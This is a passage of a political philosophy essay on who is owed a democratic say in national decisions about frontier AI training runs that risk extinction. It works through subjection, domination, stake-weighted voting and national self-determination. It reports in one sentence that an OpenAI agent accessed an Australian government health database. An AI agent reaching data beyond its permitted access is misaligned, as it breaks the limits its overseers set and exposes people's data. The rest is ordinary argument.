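Its defenders can answer this objection by reading the law as a conditional duty on everyone to treat waste before discharging it. Everyone in the country is then subject to the law and may vote on it. But this gives the people who drink the water a vote for the wrong reason, because they might one day become polluters and not because the water might poison them.

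A licensing law for frontier models, such as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, has the same structure. On the narrow interpretation, only the few developers who would need a licence have a claim to a say in it. On the conditional interpretation, all Americans have a claim, since any of them would need a licence if they developed such a model. A voter in Ohio then qualifies as a potential developer, and the risk to his life is irrelevant. The nurse qualifies only if Congress extends the law to people in Kenya.

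### Laws that reach the whole world

Robert Goodin argued in a 2016 article that legislatures often bind people outside their territory. States make terrorism and drug trafficking crimes wherever they take place, even when committed by people who have never set foot in the country. The USA PATRIOT Act, for example, prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists. US federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, but a number of criminal laws do apply abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). Goodin concluded that if being bound by a law earns a say in it, everyone in the world should have a say in these laws. He wrote that theorists who turn to the all-subjected principle to keep electorates roughly as they are "will be sorely disappointed".

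Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* that even an ordinary domestic law can be phrased as a command to everyone in the world, such as "Do not steal on American territory, or you will face punishment under American law." She was very unlikely to steal anything when she lived in Britain, but British criminal law still bound her. If the likelihood of breaking a law does not affect whether it binds someone, then American theft law binds people in Nairobi too.

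Goodin's argument gives the nurse a say in American law, but she would have the same claim if nobody had ever trained an AI model. Her claim strictly covers only the laws that bind her, such as the ban on supporting terrorists. If she exercised it by voting for members of Congress, she would also gain some influence over AI policy, because they vote on that too. That influence would be a side effect of how legislatures work, and a state could take it away by narrowing the reach of its criminal law.

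Goodin's critics recommend that states limit the reach of their laws. Miller doubts that a law most foreigners have never heard of, and would never break, subjects them in any sense that matters. In his view, people are owed a say only when subjection shapes their lives by opening some options and closing others. Where states do reach too far, he thinks they should stop and cooperate with other governments against cross-border crime. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts that a state which legislates for everyone owes everyone a say, but adds that states can refrain from making such laws.

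Neither reply applies easily to the training run. Miller can dismiss a liability that foreigners can avoid by not supporting terrorists, but the nurse cannot avoid a catastrophe by behaving well. A legislature can add a clause limiting a law to its own territory, but a developer cannot limit the risk of human extinction to California, so it can spare Kenya that risk only by not creating it.

Some AI rules do bind people abroad. American export controls cover certain advanced chips that firms make abroad with American technology, and a company in another country may need a licence from Washington to resell them. The EU's AI Act binds developers elsewhere who put their models on the European market. A data centre owner in Nairobi who must comply with such rules is subjected on both the legal and the coercion readings, because the rules are laws backed by penalties. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*,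 an article on international law, argues that lawmaking of this kind violates self-determination when it subjects peoples to legal norms they have not freely endorsed.

But a foreign rule can bind people without giving them a grievance. Andrić imagines a country called Lazyland, which saves trouble by giving legal force to whatever traffic laws its neighbour Bureaucracia adopts. Bureaucracia then considers a speed limit that the Lazylanders dislike. The limit would bind them, but they have no claim to vote on it, because they chose the arrangement and the Bureaucracians do not assert authority over them. Kenya would be in a similar position if its parliament adopted American safety standards for AI by reference. Kenyans would have to obey rules written in Washington, but they could take their complaints to their own parliament.

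The all-subjected principle thus gives a strong claim to a say to the data centre's owner, who may only face a delayed shipment, and none to the nurse down the road, who could lose her life. Some of the rules that bind the owner may even exist to make her safer. A defender can say that the two have different kinds of complaint, and that the nurse's is about safety. But if the principle is meant to protect people from the power of those they cannot control, it is odd that it gives the nurse no claim when the power over her is greater.

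### Power without orders

The best case for treating exposure as subjection rests on the idea of domination, which means being exposed to another's power to interfere without having any control over that power. In Miller's account, subjection to a government supports a claim to a vote partly because it carries a risk of domination. If domination is the underlying worry, orders and penalties are only its most familiar form, and other forms should support a claim as well.

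A person can dominate others without using their power over them. The slave of a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but the master could give one tomorrow. Similarly, the company in California need not wish the nurse any harm. It decides how carefully to test its models, how well to protect their weights and how fast to proceed, and so chooses how much danger she will live with. She cannot check its decisions or leave their reach. In these respects she is worse off than a citizen under a bad law, who can sometimes evade it or move to another country.

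Tort law makes a related distinction. Goodin and Arrhenius use the doctrine of "coming to the nuisance", under which someone who builds a house beside a factory cannot claim for its fumes but someone whose house was there first can, to explain why a person who might one day move to Sweden has no present claim to vote on Swedish law. The danger came to the nurse, so she has not done anything comparable to moving next to the factory.

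In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) applies freedom from domination to world politics. He calls for a world in which states do not dominate their own members and no people, as a corporate body, is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. His ideal therefore covers private developers as well as governments. Under it, the Kenyan people as a whole could object, not only the nurse. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm extend this concern to risk in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, arguing that exposing people to a risk can wrong them by dominating them, even if the harm never occurs.

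The training run may not fit the definition, however. A master can direct his power at a particular slave, threaten her with it and make her work. The company cannot aim an accidental catastrophe at anyone or use it to get anything from the nurse, and she has no reason to flatter its executives as a slave might flatter a master. But the company does control the level of danger at will. When Anthropic postponed its pretraining, it changed the odds for people who had no way to ask for the delay and cannot prevent it from ending.

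The answer depends on whether control over the odds is enough for domination. If domination requires a power to make someone do or not do something, nobody dominates the nurse, though she is in great danger. If it requires only that someone else can decide, unchecked, whether her most basic interests are safe, she is clearly dominated. The second understanding seems closer to what makes the slave's position objectionable, because a slave whose master could kill him on a whim would have a complaint even if the master never wanted any work from him.

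A model that worked as its owner intended could also give that owner a more familiar kind of power. A company or government that could disable another country's hospitals or banks with a cyberattack could threaten people there and make demands of them. That would be domination on either understanding. A critic who thinks the risk of accidents does not amount to domination could therefore still accept that the race to build such systems threatens to produce it.

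### Does this turn subjection into being affected?

Critics can reply that this argument depends on changing the meaning of "subjected". Drivers, chemical plants and farmers who overuse antibiotics all expose strangers to risks that those strangers do not control. If such exposure is subjection, then nearly everyone is subject to nearly everyone else. The all-subjected principle would lose the precision that made it attractive, and would no longer distinguish people who are required to obey a law from people who are merely affected by what others do.

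Some theorists think the distinction between being subjected and being affected was never very firm. In *Who Should Decide?* Valentini asks what is special about coercion. It threatens autonomy by bending a person's will, but other effects also threaten autonomy by reducing a person's options, sometimes drastically. If coerced people are owed a say because their autonomy is at stake, many people who are only affected seem to be owed one for the same reason. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle might best be treated as part of the all-affected principle, which must in any case supplement it.

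Domination is still narrower than being affected, because it requires an identifiable agent with discretion over the danger. When the price of tea falls because millions of shoppers switch to coffee, the change affects Kenyan growers, but no one had the power to decide on it. Drivers have some discretion over the danger to a pedestrian, but traffic law limits it, and the pedestrian can vote for the people who make that law. The nurse cannot vote for the people who make the laws that apply in California.

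These limits do not exclude enough, though. A foreign central bank has wide discretion over interest rates, and its choices can ruin businesses in Nairobi. To exclude the bank but not the training run, one must also require that the power threaten something as important as life, which is a condition about how badly a decision might affect people. So the critics are right that the nurse is not subjected in the sense that gives the all-subjected principle its distinct appeal, and the claim that she is dominated depends partly on how badly she could be harmed.

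The argument from domination still adds something to the all-affected principle, because that principle applies to one decision at a time. If the company cancels a run, that run no longer affects anybody. But the company keeps the power to start another next month, and the nurse has no more control over that choice than she had over the last. Andrić's advice to refrain would therefore remove the particular risk but not the domination.

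The remedy may also be different. Someone under another's unchecked power needs a check on that power, and a court or an enforceable treaty limit might provide one without giving her a vote.

### Two principles for two kinds of decision

Eva Erman, a political theorist at Stockholm University, argues that theorists don't have to choose between the two principles. On her "function-sensitive" view, they regulate different functions of democracy and serve different values. A version of the all-affected principle best promotes procedural fairness and applies to decision-making in general, while a version of the all-subjected principle best promotes political autonomy and applies specifically to coercive decisions. In *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen defend the related idea that nobody can say who belongs in the demos without first saying why democracy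 is valuable.

An everyday case supports this division of labour. Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle, but thinks it can be too restrictive. If his local residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, he should be able to take part, even though the association does not coerce him or bind him by law. His claim to take part seems to rest on being affected by the plans.

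Applied to frontier AI, Erman's view explains why the nurse and the data centre owner both seem to have a claim. The owner must obey foreign chip rules, so his claim concerns political autonomy. The nurse does not have to obey anyone in California, but a decision there puts her life at risk, so her claim concerns procedural fairness and does not depend on treating a risk as a kind of command.

The view is harder to apply when one decision both coerces some people and affects the risk to others. A federal licensing law would coerce American developers and also set the level of danger for people in Kenya. The developers, and on the conditional interpretation all Americans, could claim a say because they are subject to the law. Kenyans could claim one because it affects them. Procedural fairness and political autonomy would then support different electorates for the same vote in Congress, and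 a further rule would have to settle how much weight each group should have. Without such a rule, American legislators could accept that the nurse has a claim in fairness and still let their own voters decide how much it counts.

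## If extinction would take everyone, is everyone owed an equal say?

If both Americans and Kenyans have a claim to influence American decisions about frontier AI, how much influence should each get? The usual democratic answer is one vote each, but some theorists think people with more to lose should have more influence. Extinction would kill everyone, but whether both views therefore support an equal say depends on how one measures what each person stands to lose or gain.

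### Votes and stakes

According to the proportionality principle, a person's influence over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much her prospects depend on which option wins. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) defend the principle as a better account of democracy than equal power. They regard equal votes as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they plausibly are among citizens at a general election. They argue that if democracy meant equal power for everyone, the whole world would have to vote on every important question, whereas proportionality explains why towns run their own affairs. They add that feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle anyone to more power over it.

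Part of their case is a theorem about voting on two options, x and y. I(x) and I(y) measure how well a person's interests fare under each option, and her vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can give extra value to improvements for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for x add up to its supporters' total gains from x, and the votes for y add up to its opponents' total losses from x. So x wins exactly when the total gains exceed the total losses. Under simple majority rule, x can win even when the losses are larger, because two people who each gain a little can outvote one who loses a great deal.

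The philosopher Thomas Christiano supports equal votes, but only where stakes are roughly equal. In *Global Democracy* (Oxford University Press, 2019), he imagines a world assembly with one representative for every million people, about 6,500 in all, and doubts that it would treat people as equals. International trade makes up 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others. If the assembly set trade rules, people in the more trade-dependent economies would have far more at stake but no more votes. Within a modern state, nearly all of each citizen's basic interests depend on the same institutions, so citizens' stakes are roughly equal over the whole range of issues.

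Angell and Huseby would weight votes separately for each decision instead of relying on this evening out. Each person's weight would equal her share of the decision's total effect on everyone. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail under equal votes, so each person loses on the one that matters most to her, but all three pass under weighted votes.

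They reject a rival scheme by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. It would also work badly for AI. A nurse in Nairobi would have to give up some influence over her local school to get a say in a training run in California, even though other people created the danger.

These theorists disagree about a great deal, but their views seem to converge when the threat is extinction. Everyone's life is at stake, so weighting votes by stakes gives everyone the same influence. Christiano's objection to a world assembly also loses much of its force, if the assembly deals with nothing else. Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, objects that Christiano's condition favours existing states, because shared institutions give citizens similar stakes.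 Extinction would link people's fates whether or not they shared any institutions.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 340 million people, in a world of 8.2 billion, must decide whether to allow a training run that has a one per cent chance of killing everyone. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years, so each person would lose 0.4 expected life-years. The country's residents would also receive profits and security worth 0.4 life-years to each of them. Nobody else would benefit.

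| What counts as a stake | Each resident's stake | Each outsider's stake | Residents' share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of extinction alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Losses and gains added together | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8% |
| The net change | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

In the first case, residents have 4 per cent of the influence because they are 4 per cent of the world's population. In the second, residents' stakes total 0.27 billion life-years and outsiders' stakes total 3.14 billion. In the third, residents' gain cancels their loss, so outsiders decide alone.

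Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem uses the net change, which makes sense if the aim is to find the option with the greatest total benefit. Leaving out residents whose gain exactly matches their loss does not alter the result, because they have no reason to prefer either option. But the run might kill every one of them, and it is hard to believe that good profits would leave them with no claim to a say. The net change measures how much a person should care, on balance, which option wins, but not how much power the decision-makers have over her.

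Adding losses and gains together keeps the residents in the vote, but it gives a country more influence for keeping the benefits to itself. If the gain to each resident were ten times larger, the residents' share of influence would rise from 8 to 32 per cent, and splitting the gain with foreigners would reduce their share.

Averages can also hide people's stakes. Suppose half the residents gain 0.8 life-years each and the other half gain nothing. The country's average net change is still zero, but every resident now has a net stake of 0.4, and together they hold 4 per cent of the influence, split evenly for and against. A scheme that assigned weights to countries would miss both groups. This matters in practice because governments usually negotiate as single units. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano suggests that fair bargaining would give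 states equal power, or at least power "in proportion to population and major stakes". Under the second standard, someone would have to decide whether a state with large gains and large losses has a major stake or none.

### Old age and illness

Extinction would kill everyone, but some people would lose more years of life than others. If the risk is one per cent, a 20-year-old with 60 years left loses 0.6 expected life-years, and an 80-year-old with eight years left loses 0.08. Allocating influence by expected life-years lost would give the younger person seven and a half times as much.

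Weighting each person's say by their expected remaining years would also disadvantage poor countries. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close it. People there would have slightly less influence over the risk of extinction because poverty already shortens their lives.

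Brighouse and Fleurbaey could correct for this with the function f, which can give more weight to losses suffered by the badly off. Angell and Huseby object that this would build one disputed theory of justice into the voting rules before anyone had voted on it. They also object that someone slightly disadvantaged could outweigh a person whom the decision affected far more. Unless the priority for the badly off is extreme, the second objection does not seem to fit the theorem, which gives little weight to a badly off person whom the decision hardly affects. The first objection is stronger, but it applies just as much to counting life-years, which assumes that death is worse for people the longer they would have lived.

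Alternatively, one could say that the number of years a person has left should not matter, because each person would lose everything she has. People near the end of their lives often value their remaining time highly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

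In Bowman's collection, the philosopher Axel Gosseries considers whether old people's votes should weigh less in ordinary elections. One defence of age-based rules is that they can treat people equally over their whole lives, since everyone who grows old was once young. That defence fails for a decision that may happen only once, because today's 80-year-olds never had a heavier vote on frontier AI when they were 20. Bowman reports that even for ordinary elections, Gosseries finds serious objections to the main arguments for giving old people's votes less weight.

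Illness can change which outcome is in a person's interest, as well as how much she has at stake. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if the launch succeeds, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

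Bostrom does not offer this as a policy. His later models account for safety research and for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and many recommend a short pause before launch. He also accepts that people's interests conflict. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Suppose a patient has two years to live, and the one-per-cent run gives her a ten per cent chance of a cure that would add 30 years. Allowing for the risk, she gains about 2.95 expected life-years, more than seven times what the average outsider loses. Under proportional weighting, enough patients like her could outvote a healthy majority.

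How much she has at stake also depends on the alternative. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem sets weights separately for each pair of options, so her weight in a choice between a run now and no run at all may differ from her weight in a choice between a run now and one six weeks later. A six-week delay would make little difference to a healthy young person's chance of a cure. But about 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, so some seven million would die during the delay. Any of them whom faster AI development would have saved have their lives at stake in the choice. Nobody can identify these people in advance, and there may be none, because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

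We also can't infer from a person's age or health how she would vote. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65 and finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. His example supports Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reason for holding a vote even if stakes are measurable, which is that we may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they want.

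### When only some people get the benefits

Bostrom's model treats the world's population as a whole. He mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but sets the question aside. Proportional influence depends heavily on how the benefits are distributed. Suppose that only the 0.34 billion residents of the deciding country receive the 1,400-year lives, and everyone else receives only the one per cent risk. Each resident then gains 1,346 expected life-years and each outsider loses 0.4. Residents would hold more than 99 per cent of the influence, and could vote to endanger everyone else in order to live longer themselves.

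Total life-years would rise, which is all the theorem guarantees. But proportionality was supposed to protect people with a great deal at stake from being overridden by others. Because stakes based on benefits have no natural limit, while each person has only one life to lose, 7.86 billion people could face death here with almost no influence over it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reduce the imbalance by making f count each additional century for much less than the last. Bostrom rejects a stronger version of that idea, that life much beyond 70 adds little. He thinks it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loss. If he is right, the residents do have an enormous stake, and the objection must be to giving them more influence because of it.

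Angell and Huseby assume that any plausible theory must exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Wanting a longer life is not offensive, but one could add a rule that nobody gains influence from a benefit that depends on endangering other people without their agreement. Under that rule, only the danger would count in the example, and residents would return to 4 per cent. The patient hoping for a cure could still vote for the run, but she would have one vote like everyone else.

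### Descendants, cultures and people not yet born

People care about more than their own survival. Bostrom observes that an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. Counting concern for others as an additional stake would also count some lives twice, because the grandchild already has a stake of her own.

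Much the same holds for cultures. Extinction would end every language and tradition, so no nation has a special claim on that ground. But a pandemic that killed half of humanity could wipe out a language with a few hundred speakers and leave English with hundreds of millions, so people in small cultures could reasonably claim a greater stake in preventing disasters short of extinction.

The claims of future generations are much harder to fit in. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022), Barrett and Schmidt report a fairly conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for every person alive now. They cannot vote, but some decisions about AI could clearly affect those who will exist. For example, a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for centuries would harm people born under it.

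Extinction raises a different puzzle, because the people it would prevent from existing would never be there to suffer a loss. Barrett and Schmidt discuss the related non-identity problem, which arises when a decision determines who will be born. It is hard to say that such a decision makes a person worse off if they would otherwise not have existed. Work by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that this problem may keep future people outside the all-affected principle. Ludvig Beckman denies that they fall under the all-subjected principle either, because they can repeal any law made today. His reason does not apply to extinction, which no one could repeal, but extinction would also leave no future people to be subjected to anything.

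Gustaf Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, explores giving future people "guardian angels", representatives who would vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. With one guardian for each future person, the guardians would outnumber living voters by 10,000 to one, so whoever appointed them would control the decision.

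Brighouse and Fleurbaey also accept that people who cannot take part should have trustees, but they would let the electorate as a whole act for future generations. They reject the idea that only parents care about the future as insulting and possibly self-fulfilling. If the electorate were the whole living population, this arrangement would bring proportional influence back towards equality. With a one per cent risk and lives of 70 years, each voter would represent 7,000 expected life-years besides her own. The difference between the 20-year-old's 0.6 and the 80-year-old's 0.08 would then hardly matter.

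The result depends on who the trustees are. If only residents of the deciding country were trustees, they would have nearly all the influence, so somebody would have to decide who belongs to the demos before allocating votes. A trustee might also use her extra weight to pursue her own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach is therefore better as a reason for voters to consider future people than as a way to calculate how many votes each voter should have.

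### Who sets the probability?

The calculations so far assume a one per cent chance of extinction, but nobody knows the real figure. If extinction is the only thing at stake, the figure doesn't affect anyone's share of influence, because doubling the risk doubles every stake and residents still hold 4 per cent. But once benefits count, who has power depends on the estimate. The next table keeps the residents' gain at 0.4 life-years and uses net stakes.

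| Estimated chance of extinction | Cost to each person, in life-years | Each resident's net change | Residents' share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004 | +0.396 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | +0.36 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 2 | −1.6 | 3% |

Anyone who persuaded the organisers that the risk was one in 10,000 would give the decision to the people who profit from the run. A company or government that wanted to proceed would have a strong reason to argue for a low figure, and would probably have the best access to the evidence.

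Leaving the estimate to experts does not remove the difficulty. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that experts may persuade voters but should not have extra votes, because knowing more about a subject does not give them the right to represent other people's interests. An expert panel that set the probability would have more power than any number of extra votes could give it, because it would decide how much everyone else's vote counts.

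In *Replies*, Christiano thinks a state may refuse to join an international agreement because it reasonably disagrees about how to solve a problem, but not because it holds beliefs that 97 per cent of well-informed scientists think are mistaken, such as the belief that humans are not causing climate change. For AI, this test might exclude a government that refused to look at any evidence of danger. But it could not settle whether the risk is 0.1 or 5 per cent, because scientists have reached no comparable agreement.

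Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on conflicting but reasonably informed beliefs. This works only if the weight of each vote does not depend on the disputed beliefs, and equal votes meet this condition. They admit that moral competence varies among adults, but they would similarly treat everyone above a basic threshold equally, because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank people. Angell and Huseby concede that collecting data on how much each decision affects each person might be very difficult, and perhaps too intrusive.

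The case for an equal say over extinction therefore does not require exactly equal stakes. Everyone has a life to lose, and any finer ranking of stakes depends on disputed judgements about the value of extra years, the worth of future benefits and the size of the risk. With equal votes, someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and someone who puts it at one in ten can each vote on their own estimate without first settling who is right.

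## Can a nation say that its AI policy is its own affair?

Even if everyone alive has an equal stake in avoiding extinction, a government can argue that only its own citizens should decide its policy. The Trump administration has taken this position throughout 2026. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he warned the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

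The reason Kratsios gave in New Delhi was that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would keep AI from delivering its benefits. Political theorists can offer him a better one in self-determination, a people's claim to govern its own affairs without outside direction.

### Why democracy might need borders

Sarah Song (2012), in an article subtitled *Why the demos should be bounded by the state*, defends national electorates on democratic grounds. She thinks democracy is a set of values as well as a procedure, and that the most important value is political equality. This requires equal votes, freedom of speech and conscience, and a roughly equal chance to influence decisions, which depends on money, information and motivation. Solidarity helps, because voters who care about one another are more willing to compromise and to pay for programmes that help poorer citizens take part.

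A worldwide electorate would make political equality harder to achieve. Song points out that economic inequality between states is worse than inequality inside many of them, and that voters know less about distant issues than about domestic ones. The all-affected principle also seems to require an electorate that changes with each decision. Politicians would then spend most of their energy fighting over who could vote, and representatives would not know in advance who they would answer to. A state has a stable membership, enforces its members' rights and gives them institutions in which trust can develop.

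Miller adds that equal influence depends on people deciding many things together. Over a series of votes, most people win some and lose some, but in a single vote the majority usually prevails at the minority's expense. If the world held a referendum on one training run, the losing side would have no later votes in which it might win.

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz argues that people govern themselves when their institutions reflect commitments they share, even if they dislike particular decisions. Citizens would lose this, she says, if outsiders joined in their decisions. She would rather have her department choose its own new colleagues, and sometimes choose wrongly, than have the dean impose the candidate she prefers.

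She also imagines that the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after 1945, following a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes and the American majority approved. The annexation would have been illegitimate even though every German had a vote. Enlarging an electorate can therefore destroy a people's self-government. Americans could make the same complaint if several billion foreigners outvoted them on how to run their economy.

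In *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, Perry objects to taking sovereign states as the starting point. Many states already share authority with regional organisations, or depend on donors and other governments for basic functions. Perry would ask which body should hold which powers, and would use the all-affected principle to help settle membership, territory and jurisdiction together. This argument weakens the assumption that a state must control everything within its borders, but it does not show that Americans and Kenyans would govern themselves well as one electorate.

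### Changing the agenda instead of the electorate

Miller thinks theorists have concentrated too much on who votes. He distinguishes three features of any democratic body: its constituency (who takes part), its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which issues it may decide). Ideally, a group of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for the area where they alone live. When the three do not match, changing any one of them may solve the problem. The table applies this to an American decision to allow a dangerous training run.

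| Feature | The mismatch | A possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency | Americans elect the legislators, but the run endangers everyone | Give people abroad votes or representatives |
| Domain | American law applies mainly at home, but the danger reaches every country | Confine the danger to the United States, which nobody can do with an extinction risk |
| Scope | Congress decides domestic AI policy and also how much danger the world will bear | Give an international body authority over catastrophic risk, and leave the rest to Congress |

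Narrowing the range of decisions that the American electorate makes alone would not change who belongs to it. Miller accepts that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even when no electorate controls them directly. Song recommends that states limit themselves by treaty to reduce their effects on outsiders. Her argument supports keeping a national electorate without implying that it may decide everything.

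Stilz, like Miller, thinks outsiders are usually owed fair consideration of their interests, not influence over the decision. Suppose factories in Peru pollute Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together on emissions, the Peruvians could vote to keep their factories and jobs. An international commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might protect the Bolivians better. Their complaint is that Peru has wronged them by harming them, and losing a vote would not put that right.

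For AI the numbers are reversed. Americans would make up about 4 per cent of a world electorate and would be the ones at risk of losing every vote, so they have a strong reason to prefer Stilz's commission to global democracy.

Her proposal is also closer to the all-affected principle than it first appears. She defines that principle as a right to vote or to influence a decision directly, because even a kind monarch might listen to his subjects without giving them a say. But she suggests that international courts or oversight bodies might need proportionate representation from non-Western states. Such a body would give outsiders a say, if a say includes any recognised means of influence.

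### Testing the defence on frontier AI

These arguments support a nation's claim to decide alone when the matter is mainly internal, the decision respects outsiders' basic rights, and other nations have the same liberty. In Stilz's example, the Navajo Nation's choice between English and Navajo as the language of its schools meets all three conditions. The choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but they have no right to sales or jobs there, and other peoples can choose their own school languages.

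Much of AI policy mainly affects a country's own residents. Rules on whether schools may use chatbots, or how judges may use AI, are examples. Foreigners may lose sales or wish the country set a different example, but they can make their own choice at home.

A nation's decision about a dangerous training run is not mainly its own affair, because most of the people the run could kill live abroad. Smaller incidents have already crossed borders. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australians therefore had some stake in the American rules for testing such agents.

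Americans share the danger from their country's AI policy, which makes recklessness less likely. People in other countries still have a complaint, just as people in other cars do when a driver runs a red light and risks his own life along with theirs.

Whether a training run respects outsiders' rights is harder to judge. Stilz says a people may not make decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights". Not every risk can count as such a threat, so a government could argue that its safety standards make the remaining risk acceptable. The United States cannot yet make this argument convincingly, because Congress has not set binding standards for frontier models.

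Someone outside the government would also have to check the argument, because a state that refuses all outside oversight is asking foreigners to trust its own judgement that it is not wronging them. Under the no-harm rule of customary international law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states.

The condition that others have the same liberty causes the most difficulty. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that he believed in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. In July, China submitted a position paper to the UN that called for equal AI sovereignty, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026),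 an article in the state-run Global Times.

Giving every state equal liberty to set its own AI policy is an attractive rule for ordinary AI, but it would be disastrous for AI that could cause human extinction. If ten states each ran one project with an independent one per cent chance of killing everyone, the combined chance would be nearly 10 per cent. If all 193 members of the UN did so, it would be about 86 per cent. So either no state has the liberty to run such projects, or only some do, and those states need a reason that the others could accept.

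When American officials speak of sovereignty for other countries, they mean something different. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to build sovereign AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, proposed "innovation sovereignty" in June as an alternative to trying to control every layer of the supply chain at home. This may be sensible economic advice, but a country that depends on American chips and models can lose access to them, so it does not have the liberty that the United States claims for itself.

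### Other peoples also govern themselves

Another problem with the appeal to self-determination is that other peoples can make it too. An American project that killed everyone would end Kenya's self-government. A project that succeeded could also subordinate Kenya, giving the United States much of the control it would gain through annexation, without a referendum or an army.

Stilz argues that a group is entitled to its own institutions only if its political commitments are consistent with basic justice for others. She thinks securing that justice is also the only good reason to force a self-determining people to submit to global institutions. Her view protects most of what Americans decide for themselves, including most AI policy, but gives them no right to destroy or dominate other peoples.

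An international limit on AI would still burden Americans. They might lose a medicine that a faster AI programme would have found, or have to obey inspectors they did not elect. But they would still govern their own schools, taxes and courts, whereas a catastrophe would end self-government in Kenya altogether.

The comparison is less one-sided than this suggests, because the limit would certainly reduce self-determination, while the catastrophe might never happen. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could reasonably think the limit is the greater loss, but that view is very hard to defend for someone who puts it at one per cent.

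### If one country stops, its rival may not

The argument that binding rules would let China take the lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI policy is an internal affair. If a Chinese project threatens Americans enough to justify racing against it, then one country's AI programme is other countries' business, and the American programme is the business of China and Kenya too.

The argument may still justify the American policy to a nurse in Nairobi. If Roger Dearnaley's illustrative odds for Anthropic held for countries, an American withdrawal would raise the nurse's risk from 20 to 40 per cent. She would then have good reason to want the Americans to continue.

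But both figures assume that at least one country races, and the nurse would also want to know how safe she would be if both slowed down. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in a race, 4 per cent if the United States stops alone and 1 per cent if both stop. An American official might reject stopping alone, because a Chinese lead seems worse than one extra percentage point of risk. The nurse may not care much which foreign power leads, in which case she would have little reason to accept that extra point. Even if she did care, she would be much better off if both countries held back.

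People in countries outside the race have differing views of the United States and China. An American ally that fears China may want the United States to stay ahead. Pakistan supports a China-led AI cooperation initiative, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The argument about rivals is therefore a better answer to some outsiders than to others, and American officials cannot assume the rest of the world shares their preference.

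To rely honestly on the argument that a rival won't stop, a government would have to show that it had tried to get the rival to stop as well. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) notes that President Trump wants AI left "exactly where it is", and that even Xi Jinping, China's leader, takes a different position.

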